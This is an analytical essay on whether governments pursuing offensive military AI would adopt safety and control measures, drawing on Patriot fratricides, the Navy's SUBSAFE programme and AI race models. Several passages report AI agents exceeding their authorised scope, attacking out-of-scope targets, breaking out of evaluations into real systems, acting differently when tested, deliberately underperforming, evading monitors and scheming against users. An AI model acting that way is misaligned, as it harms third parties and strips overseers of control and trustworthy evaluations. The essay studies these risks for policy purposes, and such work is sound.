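# Would governments that want offensive AI adopt safety and control measures?

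## The question, and what safety means to an armed force

Governments are building AI into drones, software that picks targets, and tools for breaking into computer networks. Researchers disagree about whether a government that wants such systems to dominate its rivals would also make the effort to keep them safe. Some expect it to, because a weapon that escapes its owner's control threatens the owner. *You Can't Win the AI Arms Race Without Better Alignment* (2024), an essay by the Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, compares an AI system with the wrong goals to a missile that explodes on the launch pad. Others argue that safety work takes time and reduces performance, so competition will push governments to skimp on it. Paul Scharre, a US defence analyst, warns in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) of a "race to the bottom" in which militaries field AI systems before they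 have finished testing them.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "safety". A gunner who asks whether a shell is safe wants to know if it will go off in the barrel, while a lawyer asking the same question is probably thinking of the school next to the target. Of the people at risk, only the gunner belongs to the organisation that buys the shell. So for any safeguard, it helps to ask who suffers when it is missing and whether that party controls spending on it.

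### The terms

An offensive system is an AI system that someone builds or uses to attack. The term covers autonomous weapons, cyber-attack agents (programs that break into networks with little human guidance), and software that plans and directs strikes without firing anything itself. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, points out that the main US policy on autonomy in weapons leaves out this last kind. The policy covers fully and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action for a commander. Such software is already used in war. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Palantir's Maven Smart System has been speeding up targeting in Iran, where US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first thirty-eight days.

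Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or operators intend, whether or not those goals are good. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses the word in this narrow sense. It notes that the Pentagon's own lexicon uses a looser definition, about whether models represent "human preferences or values". The lexicon doesn't specify whose preferences. For an armed force, they are in practice those of the chain of command, so a perfectly aligned weapon makes an aggressor more effective.

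Control is the owner's ability to direct, limit and stop a system, whether or not the system is aligned. An operator can keep a misaligned system under control by cutting it off from the internet and standing next to the power switch. An aligned drone whose radio link has failed is out of control, though it may keep doing what its owner wanted. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control more broadly, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that most writing about losing control never explains what control is. Its most useful point for military matters is that control always depends on who holds it and at what level. A cyber unit may control its agent while the ministry above the unit does not, and the people the agent is used against have no control in any case.

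Loss of control occurs when a system acts outside its owner's intentions and the owner cannot promptly stop it. Definitions differ over how severe the loss must be. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* sets the threshold at the point where a human operator can no longer prevent, constrain or revert the outcome. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves the term for much worse cases, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. An agent that operated out of control on a military network for a weekend before technicians shut it down would meet the lower thresholds but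 not the highest. The lower thresholds suit weapons better, since a weapon can do its damage in minutes.

Nobody has good data on how often an operator could step in when an AI agent exceeds its limits, but there is some informed opinion. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 national security practitioners, 87 percent of whom work or have worked for the US government. It asked whether operators could detect the problem, intervene and restore safe behaviour. About 26 percent thought this difficult or impossible, and 48 percent answered that it depends entirely on implementation. If the 48 percent are right, control depends on whether the owner pays to implement it well, so the price matters.

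The safety cost is the time, money or performance that an owner gives up to make a system safer. AI researchers often call it the alignment tax.

### One agent, one network

Suppose a military unit orders a cyber-attack agent to disable one enemy network, which connects a set of air-defence radars. This can go wrong in several ways, which need different remedies.

The agent might be aligned but insecure. It could be pursuing exactly what the unit wants, but while reading files on the enemy's machines to find its way, it could mistake text planted by the defenders for an order and attack the network it was launched from. CNAS (2026) lists exposure to hacking and manipulation among the risks of using general-purpose AI in war. From the outside, a hijacked agent can look much like a misaligned one, and many of the same tools help detect both. But hijacking requires an enemy, whereas misalignment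 can arise from training without one.

Or the agent might be controllable but used unlawfully. Suppose the radar network shares its equipment with a hospital, the unit knows this, and its commander orders an attack that will harm patients far more than the military gain could justify. The agent obeys, and the commander could stop it at any time but chooses not to. More alignment or control would not prevent the attack, because the agent is already doing what its owner wants.

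The most awkward possibility is an agent that obeys its limits in tests but not in use. On the practice range it always stops at the edge of the target network, but the range has nothing beyond that edge. The agent may have learned to disable every machine it can reach, and on the range this would look the same as the intended behaviour. CNAS describes a well-known experiment that showed the same problem. Researchers trained an agent to run through a video game and collect a coin that was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right. A real air-defence network has connections to banks, to a neutral country's telephone system and perhaps, indirectly, to the attacker's own systems, all of which such an agent could go on to disable.

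The same result can also occur when the model recognises that it is being tested. On some evaluations, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the AI company Anthropic released in September 2025, showed signs of suspecting a test more than 80 percent of the time, compared with under 10 percent for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the internal features associated with this suspicion, the model misbehaved more often. The scenarios were artificial, so the figures do not translate into a failure rate in the field, but they do mean that a clean test record is weaker evidence of safe behaviour than it used to be.

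Armed forces usually respond to a disappointing weapon by seeking a better version. That works when the problem is simple unreliability, but it can make misalignment worse. According to CNAS, a targeting system that has learned to look for the wrong things will get better at finding them as it becomes more capable.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe several incidents that came to light in July and August 2026, in which advanced AI models broke through the boundaries set for them and acted against real systems. In one case, an OpenAI evaluation ended in a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These incidents occurred in exercises run by developers and evaluators, not in military operations, so they are a poor basis for estimating how often military systems would fail.

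### Who suffers when a safeguard is missing

Some safeguards protect the state that owns the weapon. For the cyber agent, the obvious one is a check that makes it accept orders only from its own command. Without that check, the agent could harm the state that fielded it. Older automated weapons have already harmed their own side. In 2003, Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three allied airmen.

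Other safeguards protect people outside the force who have no say in the purchase, such as civilians, neutrals and those who live on the land after the fighting. For the agent, this might be a list of hospital networks that it must leave alone. For targeting software, it would be a serious check that the person at the address is the intended target. The Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, reports that inaccurate AI-generated intelligence about the identity and location of militants was used in Israeli strikes in Gaza that killed scores of civilians.

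The remaining safeguards are meant to prevent shared catastrophe, a failure large enough to harm the owner, its rivals and everyone else. The standard AI example is a barrier that keeps a highly capable model from copying itself to outside machines and running there on its own. Once a model has done this, its operators lose most of their means of changing it or shutting it down. CNAS thinks national security agencies may face this problem first, because they are the most likely to deploy models with the strongest offensive cyber skills. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some experts consider human extinction a plausible outcome of losing control, while others consider the whole scenario implausible.

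The self-interest argument applies most directly to harm to the owner, because the state that adopts the safeguard is also the state that suffers without it. It applies less well to shared catastrophe. The owner would be among the victims, so it has a motive to be careful, but it bears the full burden of its own caution and shares the benefit with its enemies, and a rival's carelessness could still destroy it. CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018) made this last point early, warning that AI systems, pathogens and computer viruses that other countries release by accident could become as much America's problem as theirs. The argument gives a state almost no reason to prevent harm to others. A government may still protect foreign civilians because of law, allies, public opinion or conscience, but those are different motives and need their own evidence.

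When a weapon harms its owner, the people hurt are pilots and gunners, not the program managers and ministers who make the decisions. Armed forces also accept many accidental deaths as part of the job. Scharre counts over 5,000 US service members who died in accidents unrelated to war between 2006 and 2020, nearly 32 percent of all deaths in the force. An institution with that record wants its weapons to work, but it will not wait until they are perfectly safe.

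### What a safeguard costs, and when anyone would notice

Many safety measures also make a weapon better. According to the Brennan Center, Ukraine made only limited use of the autonomous drones that US start-ups sent it because they were error-prone, hard to repair and easy to jam. Armed forces therefore have a practical reason to want reliability, even without an ethical argument for it. They will also trade some performance for sturdiness. Scharre notes that equipment built to military specification is often bulkier, heavier or clumsier than the commercial version because it has to survive worse conditions.

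Other safety measures make a system less useful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this trade-off as a challenge for policymakers and gives small examples. Filters on a model's inputs and outputs need extra computing power, and the design methods that offer the firmest assurances rarely perform as well as ordinary ones. A cyber agent can lose much more of its usefulness, because it would be most effective with direct access to the open internet, which a cautious owner would withhold.

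It also matters when the gap becomes visible. A weapon that misses its target embarrasses its makers on the test range. A weapon that would, once in ten thousand missions, spread beyond its target may pass every test and serve for years, and all that time the officer who refused to pay for the barrier looks thrifty. Applied to the cyber agent, the distinctions come out roughly like this:

| Safeguard | Who suffers without it | Effect on performance | When its absence shows |
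|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable recognition of the target network | The owner, whose attack fails | Improves it | In ordinary tests |
| Orders accepted only from its own command | The owner, whose weapon the enemy can turn | Small cost in speed | When testers attack the agent, or when the enemy does |
| A list of civilian networks to leave alone | Other people | Closes some routes to the target | Only if someone looks for the damage |
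| A barrier against copying itself elsewhere | At the extreme, everyone | Makes the attack easier for the enemy to cut off | Perhaps never, or in a single disaster |

Any competent armed force would buy the item in the top row, so the purchase is very little evidence of its attitude to safety. The disagreement is over the rows below.

### What it means to adopt a safeguard

People who say that a government "adopts" safety measures may mean that it states a policy, funds research, fits a safeguard to a system it fields, or keeps that safeguard in use when a war, a deadline or a rival makes it inconvenient.

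These are easy to confuse because the ones that take the least effort get the most publicity. A policy is easy to announce, and whoever issued it can often waive it. For example, the Pentagon, now the Department of War (2026), used its January 2026 AI strategy to set up a board with authority to waive requirements that are not in statute. Research funding is better evidence, but it can pay for techniques that are never used in a weapon. There is a similar gap between what AI companies promise and what they do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that the effect of their published safety frameworks depends on how well and how fully the companies implement them, and cites a study that found they had fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

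A fitted safeguard is a physical or technical feature of a system, such as the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Even a safeguard that has been written into policy and funded can be dropped when time runs short. The V-22 Osprey, a US aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane, was due to undergo 103 tests for a dangerous airflow condition called vortex ring state. Scharre relates that the programme ran only 33 of them because of schedule pressure. In April 2000 the condition caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The policy was sound and funded, and self-interest should have worked best here because the people at risk were the military's own. The relevant evidence is therefore whether a government fitted the safeguard to systems in service and kept it on even when doing so put the government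 at a disadvantage.

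## Why a government seeking dominance has its own reasons to want controllable AI

A government does not have to care about anyone else's safety to want weapons that obey it. The self-interest argument starts from there and runs as follows:

1. The government wants its orders carried out.
2. A misaligned system may fail to carry them out, or may turn on its owner.
3. Alignment work lowers that risk.
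4. So the government wants alignment work.

This argument doesn't depend on the government being decent, and it may apply more strongly to one bent on dominance, which plans to give its weapons more orders than a peaceful government does and has more at stake in each. The government also doesn't have to want alignment in particular. If engineers can't make a system pursue its owner's aims, the owner can still try to restrict what it can do, and many commanders would accept that.

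The conclusion is weaker than it looks, though, because a government can want controllable AI and still not adopt the safeguards it requires. Suppose a safeguard makes the government give up *c* and lowers the chance of some failure by *d*, and the government would lose *L* if that failure happened. A purely self-interested government adopts the safeguard when *d* × *L* is greater than *c*. Harm to other people counts towards *L* only if it also hurts the government, for example through a retaliatory strike or the loss of an ally. *c* includes anything the government might lose to a rival while it is being careful, which the next section covers using race models.

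### Who makes the argument

The Center for AI Policy addresses its version of the argument to Americans who want to beat China. It starts from a forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that whoever leads in superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage, because billions of automated scientists could work day and night on better stealth, targeting and engines. The Center replies that this only helps if the scientists are working for you. A misaligned system ordered to break into enemy servers might break into its owner's instead, if that were the easiest way to get what its training had rewarded. One ordered to design a biological weapon might cause an outbreak at home. So it wouldn't matter if China "beat" the United States to misaligned AI, since the AI would weaken whichever country built it.

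That last step goes too far. A missile that explodes on the launch pad is useless, but a misaligned AI system might work well for months before doing anything its owner regretted, and a rival could do a lot of damage with it in that time. The essay also conflates two kinds of error. An image generator that draws all-female American football teams has made a mistake that its makers would want to fix even if they had never heard of alignment. A system that pretends to accept its training and then pursues something else is a different problem and is harder to detect.

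An AI might turn on its owner because the owner can switch it off. For this reason, Turchin and Denkenberger's *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* puts owners or creators first in its list of the enemies that an advanced AI would have to overcome to reach a sufficiently ambitious goal. The chapter concerns systems that have improved themselves far beyond human ability, so it supports the extreme end of the argument and is less relevant to a targeting program. CNAS made a more practical case in *Foreign Policy* in April 2026, arguing that armed forces that want to use AI effectively will have to deal with its risks, including models that have lied to their users and schemed against them.

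Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, took a gloomier view in *Technology Roulette*, his 2018 report for CNAS. He accepts the reasons for seeking technological superiority but argues that superiority is not the same as security. He expects accidents, unforeseen effects and sabotage when armed forces adopt complex, opaque, novel and interacting technologies, and he concludes that the American security establishment will lose control of what it creates on a number of occasions. Superiority helps to deter enemies from attacking, but deterrence can't prevent accidents, because nobody chooses to have them. Technological leadership can even increase the danger, because rivals soon copy what the leader invents, and Danzig expects many of them to have lower safety standards and smaller safety budgets.

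This complaint came from within the defense establishment, and CNAS (2018) launched the report with a panel that included General James Cartwright, a former vice chair of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. But Danzig is much less hopeful than the Center for AI Policy about what care can achieve. He thinks nobody can reliably estimate the risks, which would mean that nobody knows *d* in the comparison above. He also sees no way to eliminate the risks or even stop them from growing, and he thinks keeping "humans in the loop" helps little and will help less over time. He therefore wants the military to plan for failure and to include ways of limiting the damage when it designs a system. The insecurity of digital networks shows how much harm can come from waiting until everyone depends on a technology. He also wants the United States to help its opponents keep control of their systems, which a later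 section discusses.

### Patriot: an owner that shot down its own aircraft

The US Army has always had a selfish reason to keep control of the Patriot air-defence system, because its missiles share the sky with friendly aircraft. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), the psychologist John Hawley describes how that control weakened anyway. He had worked with the system for more than thirty-five years, most recently at the Army Research Laboratory. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard was meant to fight at the edge of space in a nuclear war, when almost any risk would have been acceptable. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is much more crowded and it is easier to mistake one object for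 another.

When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraqi Scud missiles came in too fast for a person to make each decision. There were reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no disaster, and the Army was very pleased with the system. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 on the dangers of relying on it, but the paper had no effect.

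The 2003 invasion of Iraq was a poor setting for an automatic weapon because friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered real targets. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted some 41,000 coalition flights and only nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. On 22 March a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the crew fired, believing they were under attack. According to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, US Central Command blamed a faulty transponder, the device with which an aircraft identifies itself as friendly. The Defense Science Board found a wider problem with the identification system, which had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Batteries also had weak links to other radars that could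 have shown them what was in the air. Scott McCarthy's MIT thesis on the accident likewise looked for inadequate control structures, not just a broken part.

As a quick safeguard, commanders then put the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode, so that someone could take a second look before it fired. About ten days later, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and an officer at battalion headquarters told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He only wanted them prepared, but because the system was in automatic mode, his order allowed it to fire, and the first available launcher did. There was no missile to intercept, and the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead.

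The Army had every reason to keep control of the weapon and had an operator at the console, but in Hawley's view, an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. This is partly why Danzig's doubts about humans in the loop deserve attention. The person who is meant to intervene may have nothing to do for twenty-three hours and then have a minute to understand what is happening.

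After the second accident, the Air Force forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific approval. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to get that approval, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, no more missiles came. The Army later added oversight to the chain of decisions and taught crews to question the system's output. SpaceNews' *Congress Wants More Details on Missile Defense Work* reports that lawmakers wanted annual reports from the Army, including test results and the funding for fixes, until it had solved the problem. Yet in 2017 Hawley found that training was not substantially longer and that crews moved to other jobs before they had mastered this one. Similar errors continued to occur in operational tests, especially when events did not go as scripted.

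This case supports the self-interest argument fairly well. The Army responded drastically within days of harm to its own side. But the response followed deaths that an Army-funded psychologist had warned of eleven years earlier. The Army also found it easier to change a procedure than to keep skilled people in the same job, and it could safely stop the batteries from firing only because the enemy had stopped firing missiles at them.

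### SUBSAFE: a safeguard that could stop the ship

The US Navy went much further after it lost the nuclear submarine USS Thresher, which sank with all 129 people aboard during a test dive in April 1963. Investigators thought that a pipe joint had probably failed and let in seawater. Inspectors had found warning signs during the submarine's last spell in the shipyard. They had tested 145 of its roughly 3,000 silver-brazed joints with ultrasound, on condition that the checks did not delay the ship, and about 14 percent of those tested fell below standard. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan gave these figures to the House Science Committee in October 2003.

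Within two months of the sinking, the Navy set up SUBSAFE, a certification programme that covers only the parts of a submarine that keep the sea out or help the boat recover from flooding. Builders have to produce evidence that each part's design, material, workmanship and testing meet the requirements. An engineer's opinion doesn't count as evidence, and the Navy treats a part with missing records as uncertified. A boat needs its certificate to operate without restriction down to its full depth. Later work on a covered part has to meet the same standard of proof, and auditors inspect the boats and the yards. The manager responsible for the schedule can waive a requirement only if separate technical and safety authorities agree.

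Sullivan told the committee that the Navy lost sixteen submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. Since then it has lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank with 99 men in 1968 and did not have SUBSAFE certification. The comparison slightly overstates SUBSAFE's effect, since the earlier period includes some very primitive boats and submarine design improved for other reasons too. Still, better design alone probably doesn't explain the drop from one loss every three years to one in six decades.

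The Army and the Navy belong to the same government and had the same kind of interest in not killing their own people, so that interest alone cannot explain why the Navy did more. One difference is that a flooded submarine is lost with everyone in it, which nobody can dismiss as an acceptable rate of error. Another is that SUBSAFE mostly takes up time in a shipyard, away from combat. The most important difference may be that someone outside the programme can say no. Hawley counts nuclear submarines among the few organisations that stay highly reliable in dangerous conditions, and says that Patriot units have never qualified. He adds that several such organisations had to build subcultures that often put them at odds with their own services.

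An AI version of SUBSAFE would be harder to carry out than the Navy's, because an inspector can test a pipe joint against a standard, but nobody can yet examine a model and certify what it will pursue in a new situation. A careful armed force could still copy SUBSAFE's narrow scope and certify the few components that limit the damage, such as the barrier around a cyber agent and the mechanism for shutting the agent off, without claiming to certify the agent's aims.

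### Agents that exceeded their orders in 2026

Armed forces can no longer treat disobedient AI as a problem only for future systems. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had begun to release that month. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in a simulated security exercise, Astra carried out complete attacks on targets outside the scope of the test in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Astra still occasionally attacked out-of-scope targets after AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only certain listed, local parts of the environment were in scope.

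Astra also often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. As with the Patriot officer's "ready", an ambiguous message ended up serving as authority to attack.

AISI regards the use of simulations as the main limitation, because the model may have noticed signs that the environment wasn't real and behaved differently. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes the broader point that many alarming findings come from situations that researchers deliberately staged. AISI had also switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block cyber attacks, so the result is a poor guide to what the public version does. It may be a better guide to military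 use, because a unit that wants to attack networks also has to switch off such classifiers.

OpenAI reports nearly the opposite ranking from its own alignment evaluations, in which Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. The findings could both be true because the tests covered different situations, but a buyer who read only one would have too much or too little confidence in Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

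Real incidents are harder to dismiss. In July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that autonomous AI agents had breached its systems. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had broken out of one of its internal cyber evaluations, according to Help Net Security.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an accident there too. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems and found that agents under test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. OpenAI, whose model was among those involved, notes that the instructions named the networks the agents could attack but did not specify how they could use the open internet. AISI considers this a possible contributing cause. Anthropic traced four incidents to evaluations in which people had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, when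 a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. As with Patriot, human mistakes and machine behaviour both contributed, and it is hard to say how much of each accident was due to misalignment.

If the 29.2 percent rate held in the field and each run were independent, a unit that launched ten such agents would have about a 97 percent chance that at least one attacked something off limits. At the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, the chance would be about 48 percent. The real figures are unlikely to match these, but a commander could still conclude that written limits are not enough and that an agent like this should have no route to friendly networks.

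The commander might also conclude that the agent is worth having. AISI built a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, at a median computing cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, which strayed much less often in AISI's other test, failed every time. So a unit that chose Sol because it strayed less might have ended up with a model that could not do the job.

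It also matters whose systems the agents broke into. The July breach hit Hugging Face, and Help Net Security reports that another OpenAI agent broke into the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal. The agents' owners suffered embarrassment and delay, but the systems belonged to other organizations. An armed force might see that as a reason for more care, because an unplanned attack on a neutral country could bring that country into a war. Or it might decide that it can tolerate an agent that strays mostly into foreign networks.

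### Where the premises are weak

The argument assumes the government believes in the danger. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, an article on US military procurement, gives reasons it might not. People underestimate how long projects take and look for evidence that confirms what they hope. The American military also has a "can-do" culture and tends to credit technology with its victories, and programme managers competing for money have a motive to overpromise. Even a minister who acts only out of self-interest could fail to buy a useful safeguard, because everyone who briefs the minister wants the programme to go ahead.

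However, ignorance of misalignment is becoming a less convincing excuse for governments. CNAS (2026) observes that no major American developer disputes that the problem is real and unsolved, so a government can now learn about it from the companies that sell it models. Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most respondents in the survey of 111 national security practitioners mentioned earlier put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership. These respondents know the subject unusually well, since 93 percent had worked on AI policy in some capacity, according to Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*. Some public money is also going to alignment research. AISI announced in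 February 2026 that its Alignment Project, which it runs with outside partners, had reached £27 million and was funding sixty projects. That is a large sum for research, though less than the price of one modern fighter aircraft. Belief among experts may still not be enough, since the Army had its own expert on Patriot for a decade before the accidents.

A government that believes in the danger and tests for it still faces the problem that a system may behave well only when it is being watched. CNAS notes that some models also do badly on purpose when they recognise an evaluation. The Center for AI Policy adds that training against dishonesty can backfire by teaching a model to recognise what would expose it, which would leave the government with a system that is better at hiding its dishonesty.

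The usual reply is to keep monitoring a model after testing ends. Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues for this from Anthropic's experience with one of its models. Anthropic reviewed the model for twenty-four hours before wider internal use, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, while the company was monitoring the model in use. The Institute therefore recommends that owners introduce a model in stages, monitor it continuously and renew its authorisation at intervals. This is sensible for a company with a reliable network connection. In a war, however, an agent inside an enemy network may have to stay silent to avoid discovery, and a drone may lose its radio link to jamming, so the owner could lose sight of the system when it has most reason to watch. Monitoring can also fail without these obstacles,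 as OpenAI found when Astra-class models were able to evade its monitors after researchers instructed them to try.

Honest testing can also miss rare faults. If a fault appears once in ten thousand missions, as in the earlier example, a government that runs a thousand realistic trials has a 90 percent chance of never seeing it. It would need about 30,000 trials to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the fault even once. Engineers will fix the faults that do show up, since commanders complain about those, and the improved system will look more trustworthy than the old one. Commanders may then use it more widely and watch it less. The Army did much the same with Patriot after 1991, when it came to rely on the automatic mode because there had been no disaster.

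A defender of the self-interest argument can reply that work on common faults sometimes uncovers the causes of rare ones. Near misses can also be studied in place of disasters, if somebody records them. In a two-stage search for incidents like its four known cases, Anthropic flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review and found no other incidents as bad. An armed force that kept such records and shared them across its units would learn a lot from its near misses. But a country cannot learn from its first catastrophe if it does not survive it. Danzig therefore stresses limiting the damage, because a barrier can contain a fault that no one has found yet.

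If control measures work and a government gets offensive AI that does exactly what it is told, the government is safer, but everyone it means to attack is in more danger. A ruler who plans an atrocity with human forces needs many people to go along with it, and soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, just as officers sometimes refuse to join a coup. An obedient machine removes that obstacle. Alignment work that makes a weapon more reliable therefore also makes aggression easier, and people who promote it by appealing to governments' self-interest should expect some of the benefit to go to aggressors.

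There is a decent case that the rest of the world still gains something when an aggressor controls its weapons. The aggressor can call them off, so its enemies can threaten it or make a deal with it. Danzig's distinction between attacks and accidents matters here because deterrence can influence a deliberate attack but not a weapon that nobody controls. A controlled system is also less likely to cause a shared catastrophe. But deterrence protects those who can retaliate or have allies who will. A small country without allies, or a minority inside the aggressor's own borders, gains very little from the aggressor's control over its weapons.

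## How rivalry can lead a government to accept a risk of catastrophe

Suppose a government and one rival are each developing a cyber-attack system. If no disaster occurs, the government has a 40 percent chance of finishing first with careful development and a 60 percent chance with fast development. The risk of disaster is 1 percent with careful development and 10 percent with fast development. These numbers are made up for illustration.

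Let winning cost nothing, losing to the rival cost *L*, and disaster cost *D*. (In the previous section *L* meant the harm from a failure. Here it means the harm from coming second.) The expected costs are:

- careful: 0.01 × *D* + 0.99 × 0.6 × *L* = 0.01*D* + 0.594*L*
- fast: 0.10 × *D* + 0.90 × 0.4 × *L* = 0.10*D* + 0.36*L*

Speed raises the government's expected loss from disaster by 0.09*D* and lowers its expected loss from defeat by 0.234*L*, so the government prefers speed unless *D* is more than 2.6 times *L*. A government that thinks disaster would be twice as bad as defeat will therefore accept ten times the risk of disaster, even though it counts the whole disaster as its own loss, as it should under the self-interest argument.

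Optimism about the risk makes this much worse. If the government believes the fast path carries only a 3 percent risk, speed adds 0.02*D* and saves 0.206*L*, so it will choose speed unless it thinks disaster would be more than about 10.3 times as bad as defeat. Suppose the true risk is 10 percent and the government thinks disaster would be five times as bad as defeat. It should be careful by its own standards, but it will choose speed because someone told it the risk was 3 percent.

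*D* again counts harm to other people only if it also hurts the government, so it may be smaller than *L*. *L* depends on what the government believes. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which leaders see coming second as infinitely bad and it becomes rational to dismantle the safeguards.

### When the rival can cause the disaster

The discussion so far has covered only failures of the government's own system. If the rival's system could also cause a catastrophe that destroys both sides, the case for caution is weaker.

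Suppose only the side that finishes first risks causing a disaster, and the rival is developing fast, with a 10 percent risk. If the government is careful, it finishes first 40 percent of the time with a 1 percent risk, and the rival finishes first 60 percent of the time with a 10 percent risk, so the total chance of disaster is 6.4 percent. If the government also goes fast, the total is 10 percent. Caution now removes only 3.6 percentage points of risk, compared with 9 before, so the government prefers speed unless *D* is more than five times *L*.

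If the rival's risk were above 28 percent, going fast would lower the total chance of disaster by making the rival less likely to finish first. A government in that position could cut corners on safety while sincerely believing that it was protecting the world, and its rival could be reasoning the same way.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* goes further, arguing that when every player bears the cost of failure, players race however large the catastrophe would be. This holds if a government's own caution doesn't change the chance of disaster, because its expected loss from the catastrophe is then the same whether or not it races. In the example above, caution still makes some difference to that chance, so a large enough catastrophe would still deter a government from racing.

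### The leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity

These examples held the rival's speed fixed, but a real rival responds. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which every team chooses its safety level knowing that the others are choosing theirs too.

Each team has a capability *c* and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so each unit of safety slows the team by one unit, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. A team receives 1 if it wins and succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins and succeeds, where *e* is enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, when a team doesn't mind which team succeeds, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

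Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard has two options:

1. It can accept defeat. The leader succeeds with probability *s*, so this is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to the laggard.
2. It can overtake, by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. It then wins and succeeds with roughly that probability, so this is worth about *s* − Δ.

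Overtaking pays if *s* − Δ is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without provoking the laggard, so it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or full safety if its lead is at least as large as the enmity. With a lead of 0.2, the model gives these results:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Payoffs (leader, laggard) | Payoffs if both were fully safe |
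|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0.2, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.4, 0.2 | 1, 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 1, 0.8 | 1, 0.8 |

The leader always wins the race, and at enmity 1 it causes a disaster four times out of five. At enmity 0.5 the teams would both do better if they both took full precautions. But if the leader did, the laggard could overtake it with a safety level of nearly 0.8 and get a payoff of nearly 0.8, more than the 0.5 it would get by losing. At enmity 1 the laggard wouldn't even gain from an agreement to take full precautions, because it gets nothing whether the leader succeeds or destroys everyone.

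This is a severe test for the self-interest argument because the teams in the model know the risk and suffer from the disaster themselves. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, point out that giving every team a payoff of 0 in a disaster assumes that the disaster affects them all equally. If some of the harm fell on people outside the race, the teams would have even less reason to be cautious.

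Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when each team's capability is set by chance. For two teams with enmity 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2, their formulas give no risk of disaster when neither team knows any capability, including its own. A team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners would help it. The risk is 33 percent when each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent when each knows both. With five teams that all know each other's capabilities, the risk rises to 67 percent.

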